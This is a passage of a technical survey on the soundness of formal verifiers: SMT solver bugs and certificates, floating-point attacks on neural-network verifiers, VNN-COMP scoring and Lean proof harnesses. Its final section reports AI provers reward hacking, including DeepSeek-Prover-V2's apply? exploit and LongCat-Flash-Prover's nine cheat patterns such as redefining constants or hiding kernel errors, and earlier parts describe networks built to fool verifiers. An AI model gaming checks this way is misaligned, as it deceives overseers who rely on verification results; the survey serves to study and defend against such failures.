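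Of the 157 soundness bugs in Z3, 56 were in two logics for text strings, and only 14 were in plain linear arithmetic, which verifiers use far more. Shah and colleagues' solver doesn't support strings, bit-vectors or nonlinear arithmetic, but it could handle over 90% of the queries they collected from Dafny, F* and Verus projects. However, OpFuzz tested each logic in proportion to the number of example formulas available, so the distribution of bugs partly reflects how much it tested each logic. Even if bugs are rare in the logics verifiers use most, that gives little protection against someone who is looking for a false accept.

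### Fuzzing with language models

Fuzzers usually test only the *theories* they were written to cover. A theory gives the solver rules for a kind of data, such as whole numbers or sets, and solvers keep adding new theories. Researchers first asked language models to write complete test formulas, but about half were invalid.

*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead used GPT-4 to write the generators. The model reads a theory's documentation, summarizes its grammar, and writes a Python program that produces random expressions. The tool runs 20 sample expressions through the solvers and returns any errors to the model for correction, for up to ten rounds. The fuzzing then runs without a language model. The tool takes formulas that triggered bugs in the past, removes parts of them, fills the gaps with newly generated expressions, and compares the solvers' answers.

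It produced about ten million formulas, of which 727 triggered a bug. After removing duplicates, Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5. Developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40. The 45 bugs were 35 crashes, six invalid models and four soundness bugs (three in Z3 and one in cvc5). A crash stops the verification, and an invalid model comes with a correct "satisfiable" answer, so at most four of these bugs could make a verifier accept a faulty program.

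The language model mainly broadened coverage. Eleven of the bugs involved new or solver-specific theories that earlier fuzzers could not test. These results are weak evidence about what a current model could find by studying a solver's source code, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and only had to turn documentation into test generators.

### The finite-field bug in cvc5

cvc5 has a theory of finite fields, in which arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. Its main use is in checking *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing their private inputs. Some blockchain systems that hold hundreds of millions of dollars rely on them.

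The developer expresses the computation as a *circuit*, a system of polynomial equations over a finite field. For example, a true-or-false value w gets the equation w(w − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. To check that w can have no other value, a verifier adds the constraints w ≠ 0 and w ≠ 1 and runs cvc5 to search for a solution. An "unsatisfiable" result means that the circuit restricts w to 0 and 1.

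Circuits often contain sums of bits, such as b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂. If a solver analyses such a sum together with the equations that force each b to be 0 or 1, the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of bits. cvc5's *split solver* therefore analyses the sums and the bit equations separately and passes information between the two parts. As a shortcut, it also concludes that there is no solution if a sum of n bits has to equal 2ⁿ or more, because the largest value that n bits can represent is 2ⁿ − 1.

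The shortcut is valid only if every term really is a bit. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how the code applied it before checking this. Given the equation 2w₀ + w₁ = 4, the solver did the following:

1. It rewrote the left side as a sum of two bits, although nothing in the formula required w₀ or w₁ to be a bit.
2. It compared 4 with 2² and concluded that two bits could not add up to 4.
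3. It answered "unsatisfiable".

The equation has several solutions, including w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0.

TBTL found the bug while testing NAVe, its own verifier for circuits written in the language Noir. The fix moved six lines of code so that the solver first confirms that every term is a bit. One of the split solver's original authors reviewed the fix, and cvc5's developers merged it on 27 February 2026.

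NAVe and the open-source version of another verifier, Picus, both use the split solver, so either could in principle have passed a faulty circuit, though TBTL does not report that this happened. The shortcut gave wrong answers only when at least one term lacked the equation that restricts it to 0 or 1. If a developer forgets that equation, a dishonest user of the circuit may be able to choose another value, and a verifier ought to catch that mistake.

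The fuzzers would have had trouble finding this bug. STORM builds its formulas with Z3 and can test only logics that Z3 supports. Once4All tests solver-specific features by comparing versions of the same solver, so it misses wrong answers that every version gives.

### Certificates

The usual reply to all of these bugs is that nobody should have to trust the solver, because a simpler program can check its certificate. For the two-line program above, the certificate could be:

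1. From y = x + 1 and y = 0, conclude that x = −1.
2. From x = −1 and x ≥ 0, conclude that −1 ≥ 0, which is false.

The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. In the cvc5 example, no valid steps lead from 2w₀ + w₁ = 4 to a contradiction, so a correct checker with rules for finite fields would have rejected any certificate of unsatisfiability.

Certificates are well established for *SAT solvers*, which handle formulas in which every variable is either true or false. The standard format is DRAT, in which a certificate is mainly a list of *clauses* (statements joined by "or") that the solver adds to the formula until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose the formula consists of the clauses "a or b", "a or not-b", "not-a or b" and "not-a or not-b". The certificate can add the clause "a". To check this step, the checker assumes not-a. Then "a or b" requires b and "a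 or not-b" requires not-b, so a must be true. The other two clauses then require both b and not-b, which is the contradiction that completes the proof. DRAT also permits some clauses that don't follow from the formula, provided that adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

Researchers can extend the DRAT format without asking users to trust more code. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) adds lemmas that a certificate can prove once and reuse, then translates the certificate back into ordinary DRAT. If the translation contains an error, an ordinary DRAT checker should reject its output.

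SMT certificates are harder because they also have to justify reasoning about numbers, lists, strings and other data. cvc5 can write them in several formats, including the older LFSC. According to Shah and colleagues, cvc5's own format, the cooperating proof calculus (CPC), supports more theories than Alethe, which the checker Carcara can read. Two programs check CPC certificates: Ethos, written in C++, and Logos, written in Lean. Z3 has its own certificate format, which omits details and does not cover all of Z3's theories and features.

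A proof assistant can also check certificates. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a Lean tactic that sends a goal to cvc5 and rebuilds the resulting certificate as a Lean proof. On most of the test problems, checking took less than ten times as long as with Ethos. Lean-SMT's advantage is a smaller trusted base, since Ethos users must trust both the Ethos kernel and the file that defines CPC's rules, where a wrong rule would let false certificates through. SMTCoq, a similar tool for Rocq, uses a checker that has been proved correct, but it verified fewer certificates because that design is slow to adapt when solvers change.

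Some certificates contain *holes*, which are steps that the solver states without justification, much like `sorry` in Lean. Ethos and Lean-SMT verify every step except the holes, so a certificate with a hole does not fully establish the answer.

*Preprocessing*, in which the solver simplifies the formula before it starts searching, is another common gap. If a faulty simplification turns a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, the solver can write a valid certificate for the simplified formula, but that certificate proves nothing about the original. The Z3 bug that STORM found with A and B was in a simplification step, so such faults do occur. A certificate has to start from the original formula and justify every change to it, so the developers must add certificate support to each simplification the solver uses.

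Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues wrote for program verification, largely avoids the problem by doing little preprocessing. It has about 13,600 lines of code and writes a certificate for every "unsatisfiable" answer in eDRAT, an extension of DRAT. Shah and colleagues checked every certificate from their experiments, about 16,000 by their percentages, and all the checks succeeded except one that ran out of time. However, eDRAT cannot record preprocessing, and Sundance still has to do some to convert the formula into clauses. The checker also uses other SMT solvers to confirm individual steps about theories. A bug in one of those solvers could let a false step through, although the steps are much smaller than the original queries and leave less room for error.

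### What certificates cost and who checks them

Shah and colleagues also measured how many queries each solver could finish within 60 seconds when it had to produce certificates:

| Source of queries | Z3 without certificates | Z3 with certificates | cvc5 with certificates | Sundance with certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus (new projects) | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Dafny | 98.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
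| F* | 97.8% | 97.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

Producing certificates made little difference to Z3 on the F* queries but caused it to fail on almost a third of the Dafny queries. The comparison between solvers favours Z3, because every query came from a project that its developers had already verified with Z3. If Z3 had failed on a query, they would have rewritten the program until it succeeded. The table also doesn't show how producing certificates affected cvc5, because the experiment ran cvc5 only with certificates turned on, and it leaves out the time needed to check them.

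When a query fails, the programmer has to simplify the program or add hints, so a drop from 98.0% to 66.5% would be very disruptive. Shah and colleagues write that program verifiers do not check solver proofs. The verifiers' developers have also tuned them for Z3, whose certificates cover less of its reasoning than cvc5's do. So anyone who verifies a program with one of these tools still has to trust most of Z3's half a million lines of code, even though techniques exist for removing much of it from the trusted base.

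### When the verifier asks the wrong question

A certificate shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula correctly describes the program. Dafny, F* and Verus each contain a large translator that turns programs into formulas, and an error in the translator can cause a false accept even if the solver's answer is correct.

Suppose the two-line program from earlier runs on a system that stores x in 32 bits and wraps around to zero after the largest value. If x is 4,294,967,295, then x + 1 is 0 and the program divides by zero. A translator that treats x as an ordinary whole number will still produce the three constraints above. The solver will correctly answer "unsatisfiable", the certificate will pass every check, and the verifier will approve a program that can crash. This is a soundness bug in the verifier, not a misformalization, because the programmer's specification was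 correct.

The axioms that a verifier adds to its queries carry a similar risk. If one axiom gives every list a first element and another implies that the empty list has none, the axioms contradict each other. Every query that includes them is then unsatisfiable, so the verifier could approve any program. Developers can look for such contradictions by giving the solver the axioms alone. An "unsatisfiable" answer reveals a problem, but an "unknown" answer doesn't show that the axioms are consistent, since the solver may have failed to find a contradiction.

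Lean-SMT guards against translation errors for goals that users state in Lean. After the tactic rebuilds the certificate as a Lean proof, Lean's kernel checks that proof against the original goal, not the translated formula. If the translation changed the goal's meaning, the kernel should reject the proof. A program verifier that accepts the solver's verdict directly has no such check, so its users have to trust the translator as well as the solver.

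## Neural-network verifiers: guarantees that fail in floating-point arithmetic

Program verifiers sometimes translate a program inaccurately, but most neural-network verifiers model the network inaccurately by design, because they assume it computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results.

### The claim and how verifiers check it

The usual claim is *local robustness*. A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If it assigns the input x to class c, local robustness means that c still has the highest score for every input x′ within ε of x in each coordinate.

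In an image, the coordinates are colour values. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, researchers often use ε = 2/255, so each value can move up or down by at most two of its 255 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are far too many combinations to test one by one.

Verifiers handle this in two main ways. *Exact search* uses the fact that many networks consist of weighted sums and *ReLU* units, which compute max(0, z), so each unit either passes z on or outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes which of the two each unit does, the network is linear and easy to analyse. Mixed-integer solvers represent the two options for each unit with a 0-or-1 variable, while SMT-based verifiers split the problem into cases. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. In theory, this method either proves the claim or finds a counterexample,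 given enough time.

*Bound propagation* computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. The crude verifier from the beginning used it on a network that computes \|x\| for x between −1 and 1, and got an upper limit of 2. Better tools use tighter bounds and split the problem when the result is still too loose. Here they can split the range of x at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit is between 0 and 1 and the second is always 0, so the output is at most 1. The same reasoning gives a limit of 1 for the other half, so the correct limit for the whole range is 1.

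### How rounding breaks a proof

Double precision, a common floating-point format, stores 53 significant binary digits. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even whole numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the operations:

- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³.
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

In real arithmetic, both equal 1. Suppose a network computes its score for class A the first way and always gives class B a score of 0.5. A verifier that uses real arithmetic will prove that A scores higher, but the deployed network will output B.

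Ordinary networks don't usually contain numbers like these, but they add up thousands of products and round after most steps. The order of the additions depends on the hardware and the software library, and can change between runs. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check network computations up to a tolerance, attributes this variation to how parallel work is scheduled and to libraries that merge several operations into one.

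The verifier's own calculations also round, and if this leads it to a false conclusion about the real-number network, the verifier has a soundness bug. If the verifier is right about the real-number network but the deployed network behaves differently, the failure is closer to a misformalization, since users take the result to be about the network they run.

### Attacks on certified networks

Both kinds of error can be exploited. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues designed networks that a complete verifier wrongly certified as robust. They chose the weights so that rounding errors would make the mixed-integer solver inside the verifier give wrong answers. Bound propagation doesn't have this weakness if the verifier rounds its bounds safely.

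Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker doesn't have to choose the weights. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a standard method for making networks robust. They then left the networks unchanged and looked for inputs on which MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on a mixed-integer solver, was wrong:

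1. They darkened an image until it was barely certifiable. MIPVerify certified it at one brightness but not at a level less than one ten-millionth lower.
2. They used the verifier to find the input within ε of this image that came closest to changing the predicted class.
3. They made tiny random changes to that input, staying within ε, until the network predicted another class.

They repeated this for 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing a network's convolutional layers in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Of the 320 cases, 82 produced an input that the verifier had ruled out. The Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 when run on a graphics processor, while a method based on matrix multiplication accounted for eight on the same processor. The network had the same weights each time, so whether a certificate held depended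 on the software that ran the network.

CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier, has looser bounds, which gave it some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, which were too close to the limit for its bounds to certify. To fool CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to choose the network's weights. They included a unit that is always zero in real-number arithmetic but that rounding errors can make slightly positive, which changes the prediction. CROWN certified the network, and the attack succeeded with all five implementations. Later layers can magnify the error until the scores look normal, so the failure can be larger than the rounding error that causes it.

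A network can also be designed to misbehave only on certain machines. The example with 2⁵³ could serve as a detector, because a unit that returns 0 under one order of addition and 1 under another shows which order the machine uses, and later layers can use that result. Researchers have built classifiers that exploit such differences between the theoretical network and its deployment. A verifier can certify these classifiers even if it makes no error about the theoretical network. Laboratory tests may also miss the behaviour if the laboratory's machines don't trigger it.

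### Hidden counterexamples and ordinary bugs

Neural-network verifiers also have programming errors unrelated to rounding. As with SMT solvers, finding these errors requires a way of knowing the right answer, which nobody has for most hard problems.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by training networks to contain counterexamples chosen in advance. The training objective rewarded a wrong prediction on the planted input and correct predictions on nearby inputs found by an attack algorithm, so that the planted input would be hard to discover. They then ran stronger attacks and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed, which left 206 in 26 small networks. A verifier that certifies any of these cases has made a false accept.

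Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, some of them in more than one version or setting. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Verifier | False accepts | Cases it supported |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
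| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and it mishandled average pooling, a layer that slides a window over an image and averages the values inside. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so any other step size produced wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have fixed the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool used Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

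The two zeros are weaker evidence of soundness than they look, because a verifier can avoid false accepts by running out of time. PyRAT certified fewer of the ordinary cases than α,β-CROWN on some of the networks. Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou supported vision transformers, a type of image network that accounted for 19 of the older Marabou's 29 false accepts.

### How the competition penalises wrong answers

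Since 2020, developers have compared their tools at VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules. A tool gets 10 points for proving a true claim or finding a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. One error cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has a more than 93.75% chance of being right.

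The penalty applies only if someone can show that the answer was wrong. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a counterexample. A tool that wrongly claims a proof still gets 10 points if no competitor finds a counterexample. This happened in 2023, when Marabou reported that it had verified every problem in a set of vision transformers. No tool had found a counterexample to any of them, and Marabou's results were discovered to be unsound only later.

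Some of the competition's problems therefore have known answers. One set encodes 100 logic formulas as networks, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the α,β-CROWN team also entered a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem has a counterexample. Errors are easy to recognize in this version because "verified" is always wrong, but developers also know that in advance. The original version included ordinary cases to prevent this.

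Rounding complicates the scoring too. Suppose a violation requires an output of at least 1, and a tool submits an input whose output is 0.99995. Earlier competitions accepted such near misses within a fixed tolerance, so one tool could get credit for a counterexample while another correctly proved that none existed. In 2026, the organizers ran every submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program for running networks. The input had to meet its constraints exactly, but if the output missed its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points and the organizers didn't penalise other tools for claiming a proof.

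This means that the reference program's output counts as the network's output. If rounding in that program pushes an output over the limit, the organizers can penalise a verifier that was right about the network in exact real-number arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation.

α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026 with 2,344.0 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. The organizers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, against 3,164 problems solved. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 and finished with no points. These counts include reported violations without a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false accepts. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, which suggests that many of its 955 errors were of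 that kind.

Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they created it largely by giving instructions to an AI model. It does not appear in the list of errors, which is a good result for such a tool, but the list can't include a false accept that no competitor exposed.

### When the AI is the object being checked

When an AI writes a Lean proof, it chooses the text that the checker processes, and other people can fix the theorem in advance. A neural-network verifier takes the network itself as input, so anyone who can choose the network's weights or architecture can look for a network on which the verifier gives a wrong result. They don't have to submit a suspicious proof, because the verifier produces the whole argument.

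A false certificate applies to only one network, whereas a proof of False in Lean can be used to prove any theorem. An attacker therefore has to exploit the verifier's bug again for each network, although a reusable component could make this easy.

Whether ordinary training could produce such a network by accident depends on the kind of fault. The average-pooling bug would produce wrong bounds for any network with an unusual window step. A false accept also requires the claim to be false, but a developer could easily meet both conditions without knowing about the bug.

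Jia and Rinard's experiment is the best evidence on rounding errors. Their networks came from a normal training method and still had inputs that contradicted a certificate, so training doesn't remove the gap. But finding those inputs took a deliberate search. The random changes always succeeded when the input from step 2 was within 0.00000083 of a wrong prediction, measured by the difference between the scores. The largest difference they overcame was 0.00032, while the differences in the experiment went up to 3.7. An ordinary image would rarely come that close to a wrong prediction by chance.

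The networks designed to deceive verifiers contained carefully balanced weights, and none of these studies found such a structure in a network built for another purpose. However, Jia and Rinard mention reports that MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, occasionally gave incorrect results on large sets of problems. MIPVerify also returned "not a number" for some networks after *pruning*, a common way of shrinking a network by removing connections. Ordinary engineering can therefore cause numerical problems, but these reports do not show that training favors networks that cause them.

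Training against the verifier could change this. Some developers already use *certified training*, which computes bounds on the network's outputs during training and rewards the network for bounds that are easy to certify. If the code that computes the bounds has a bug, training could improve the bounds without making the network more robust. Training seems more likely to exploit a programming error like the one in average pooling than rounding errors, because it follows gradients, and the usual method of computing them ignores rounding. A method that tries many networks and keeps those that pass could also exploit rounding errors. None of these studies tested whether a network learns to exploit a faulty verifier, so the risk is plausible but has not been measured.

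### Rounding outward

The easiest repair is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the earlier example, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, the nearest double-precision numbers on either side of 2⁵³ + 1 are 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, so the verifier concludes that the result lies between 0 and 2. This range includes both the exact answer, 1, and the answer computed in deployment, 0.

However, the verifier has to use either the same order of operations as the deployed network or bounds that cover every possible order. If it computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 instead, nothing needs rounding and the result is exactly 1, which is correct for real numbers but wrong for the deployed network. Some verifiers account for rounding this way, but Jia and Rinard warn that their guarantees can fail if the network runs with the Winograd method or on hardware with lower precision. They recommend that developers state which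 implementations their results cover.

Another idea is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999. This would probably stop many accidental failures, but it gives no guarantee against someone who can choose the weights, because a network can magnify a tiny error until it exceeds any fixed margin.

### Modelling the deployed arithmetic

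A verifier could instead reason about the exact operations that the deployed network performs. Giving the solver exact arithmetic is not enough, because the preparatory steps have to be exact as well. Even then, the proof applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard found no deep-learning library that supports this. They also expected exact solvers to be too slow.

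*Quantised* networks avoid much of the difficulty by restricting weights and intermediate results to a coarse grid. If the exact result must be a multiple of 0.01 and the accumulated error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result, whatever the order of the operations. However, developers have to build the network this way, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers knew less about training robust quantised networks than ordinary ones.

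*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) explains why floating-point numbers are harder to model than fixed-point numbers. When a computer adds two fixed-point numbers, each digit of the result depends only on the digits in the same position and a carry from the position before. To add floating-point numbers, it first has to shift one of them so that their digits line up. The paper shows that a verifier can still solve the floating-point problem with a reasonable amount of memory if the format limits how far numbers can shift, although the running time could still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

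Any model of the deployed arithmetic also has to match what the machine does. If the order of additions varies between runs, the verifier must cover every order or the operator must fix one. Some libraries fix the order, but according to *TAO* they are considerably slower and take a lot of engineering effort.

### Verifiers that produce proofs

Certificates can protect users from errors in the verifier, as they do for SMT solvers. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added them to Marabou. The paper's test problems came from ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Marabou returned "unsatisfiable", the result that needs a certificate, on 113 of 180 queries.

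The certificate is a tree that records how Marabou split the problem into cases. For each final case, it gives a list of multipliers. Using only arithmetic, the checker multiplies the constraints by these numbers, adds them up, and confirms that the result is impossible. The proof that the absolute-value network never reaches 1.5 has two cases. When x is not negative, the output equals x, so a violation needs x ≥ 1.5, but the input range gives x ≤ 1. Adding the two constraints, each with multiplier 1, gives 1.5 ≤ 1. The case where x is negative leads to a contradiction in the same way.

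*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it can make the kind of rounding errors it is supposed to catch. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a separate checker that avoids this problem by using exact arithmetic throughout. It is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and its developers proved that the central step, which turns the multipliers into a contradiction, is sound. In their tests, both checkers accepted all of Marabou's certificates, so the tests found no certificate that had been wrongly accepted.

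Exact arithmetic is slower than floating-point arithmetic, and few verifiers produce proof certificates. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) described Marabou as the only known proof-producing verifier. Other groups have since worked on the problem, but VNN-COMP still accepts a "verified" result without a proof, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal.

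A checker like the one in Imandra would have rejected false certificates from a solver that Zombori and colleagues had fooled, because the multipliers would not have produced a contradiction in exact arithmetic. It would not catch a network that behaves well with real numbers but badly on a particular machine, because the certificate is valid for the real-number network its constraints describe. To cover the deployed network, the constraints would have to include its rounding errors.

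## Reward hacking observed in AI-written formal proofs

Developers train AI systems to write Lean proofs by using the verifier's answer directly as the reward, so researchers have been able to measure the effects of such training. Some of the systems engaged in *reward hacking*, earning the reward without doing the task its designers had in mind. In all the cases below, they did this through faults and gaps around the kernel, not through bugs in the kernel itself. Some of these faults and gaps were easy to find.

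### How a proof assistant serves as a reward

The model receives a theorem in Lean and writes a proof. The harness compiles the file and gives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded attempts, and the cycle repeats over many theorems. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

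Proof checking is attractive as a source of training reward because no human has to grade anything, and a persuasive but wrong argument should earn nothing. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) criticize such rewards as sparse, since a proof that fails at the last step gets the same zero as nonsense. But they call the rewards "perfectly accurate" and free of reward hacking, unlike the scores of a neural network trained to grade answers. That description would fit a reward based on the kernel's check of the intended theorem, but in practice the reward depends on whether the harness accepts a file, and the model may have written most of that file.

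*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that, with one added line, a proof can pass Lean's checks without proving what its statement appears to say. The line comes before the theorem and makes the plus sign between natural numbers mean multiplication. The file then proves "1 + 0 = 0", which is correct for multiplication. Lean compiles the file, the list of axioms shows nothing suspicious, and lean4checker, a tool that runs the kernel again on the compiled file, reports no error. When asked to print the theorem, Lean displays 1 + 0 = 0.

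So a harness has to establish several things beyond "it compiled":

- The theorem exists. Lean can finish a file without an error even though it never added the theorem to its results.
- The statement matches a reference copy that the prover could not edit. The harness should compare the two in Lean's core language, because the same text can mean different things.
- The proof contains no placeholder such as `sorry`.
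- The proof depends only on permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
- Nothing else in the file has changed the definitions or notation that the statement uses.

Rute adds that the harness shouldn't get its list of axioms from Lean's command for printing them, which is interface code that may have bugs. In the same thread, Niels Voss points out that a metaprogram can change what that command does. Two volunteers had already written tools for most of these checks by May 2025, and Lean's developers have since released an official tool, comparator.

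The main objection is speed. Chris Bailey, also in Rute's thread, argued that replaying a whole library through the kernel suits a high-profile result but is too slow for a training loop. A few days later, in the discussion *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), Rute proposed a compromise. Training would use a fast checker, with occasional thorough checks to catch its bugs, and anyone publishing a result would run the thorough checker. This protects the published scores, but between thorough checks a model could still learn to exploit whatever the fast checker misses.

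### The `apply?` fault and DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a family of Lean provers that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version produced "proofs" that relied on a fault in Lean's `apply?` tactic. A user who is stuck types `apply?` to search the library for a theorem that completes the current step. A finished proof would not normally contain it.

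Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain what went wrong:

1. The proof called `apply?` at a step it had not justified. The tactic filled the gap with an internal placeholder and logged no error.
2. The proof also used cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, in a way that caused a mismatch of universe levels.
3. When Lean met the mismatch, it stopped working on the theorem before the stage that sends it to the kernel. The usual warning about a placeholder never appeared.

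In one case, the task was a 2005 problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, which asked for a proof that a × b is at most n. The proof rewrote this inequality in terms of cardinal numbers and called `apply?` on the result, which left the entire theorem unproved. Lean then reported no errors, although the theorem was missing.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, and two were for the harder PutnamBench. Lean users were discussing the case on their chat server by 7 May 2025. Bodla and Yang (2026) write in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* that DeepSeek's own paper reported the exploit. Lean 4.20.0 fixed the bug.

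This was a bug outside the kernel, combined with a harness loophole. The kernel never received the theorem, so it couldn't reject it. For the same reason, Rute disagreed with those who said that DeepSeek should have run lean4checker. That tool checks what the compiled file contains and can't detect that the expected theorem is missing. A harness that looked for the theorem by name would have caught all three proofs.

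The missing steps may still have been true. In the miniF2F proof, GasStationManager found that `apply?` replaced a failed attempt to prove the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, which is well known and true. The harness wrongly reported that the model had proved it.

Three proofs sounds like a curiosity, but Bodla and Yang's experiment suggests that the habit was more common. They didn't train anything. They ran the released 7-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench in two ways, either sampling complete proofs independently or using a tree search. In the search, the model proposes plans in ordinary language and writes several proofs for each. A plan's score depends partly on the share of its proofs that compile, and the search spends more attempts on high-scoring plans. Bodla and Yang then listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. They removed those that depended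 on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, even though the word `sorry` did not appear in the text:

| Attempts per problem | Proofs removed, independent sampling | Proofs removed, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

In published results, the same model scored 1.4% on PutnamBench with 32 attempts, or about nine problems. Four fake proofs would be a large share of such a score, though the comparison is rough because the evaluations differ.

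Bodla and Yang decline to attribute the higher counts in the last column to the search procedure, although the search directs effort to wherever proofs compile, including fake proofs. They claim that an evaluation that relies on the compiler needs a kernel-level audit.

Bodla and Yang's description also differs slightly from the earlier one. A theorem that Lean has dropped has no axioms to list, but the theorems they describe evidently remained, with a placeholder inside. They link their cases to the same fault, which may have had more than one outcome. Either way, the harness needs to check both that the theorem exists and which axioms it uses.

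Rute worried that the next bug of this kind might be harder to spot. An `apply?` in a finished proof looks odd to any reader, but `grind` routinely finishes difficult steps in one word. If `grind` had a similar bug, a reader could not tell a fake proof from impressive automation.

### LongCat-Flash-Prover and the editable file

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest record of hacking during training. It describes a 560-billion-parameter prover trained at the Chinese company Meituan. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of training attempts that passed the harness rose sharply, and the researchers investigated and found that the model was cheating.

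Their harness followed existing open-source practice. It checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem still had its original text. The model could edit everything else in the file, which is useful for honest work because a long proof often needs its own lemmas and definitions. Wang and colleagues sorted the cheats into nine patterns:

- replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name;
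- telling Lean to stop reading the file before it reached the theorem;
- declaring a convenient axiom;
- adding a contradictory premise that applies to the whole file;
- redefining a function or concept that the statement mentions;
- giving a symbol such as "divides" a new local meaning;
- changing a definition that the problem supplies;
- using metaprograms to bypass normal processing or hide the kernel's errors;
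- marking a circular argument as "unsafe", which turns off Lean's termination check.

They illustrate the patterns with a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. For every n in a non-empty set S of positive integers, S also contains every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, and the task is to show that S contains all positive integers. If the file stores 2025 as a named constant and the model changes it to 15, the theorem's text stays the same, but the difference becomes zero. Every positive integer divides zero, so the theorem follows almost at once.

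All nine patterns are harness loopholes, and those that redefine something also create a misformalization. Even hiding the kernel's errors isn't a kernel bug, because the kernel did report them.

For the repair, Wang and colleagues wrote a parser that turns Lean files into syntax trees. It compares the tree of the original problem with that of the submission and rejects submissions with suspicious components. They put this check into the reward and resumed training from step 80. According to their pass-rate curves, it suppressed the cheating. They also had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems and counted how many survived as they added checks:

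| Checks | Faulty reward (step 100) | Repaired reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax-tree check also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The check on the target theorem removed only four of the hacking model's proofs, while the syntax-tree check removed 713. Almost all of the model's hacks were in places that the old reward didn't cover.

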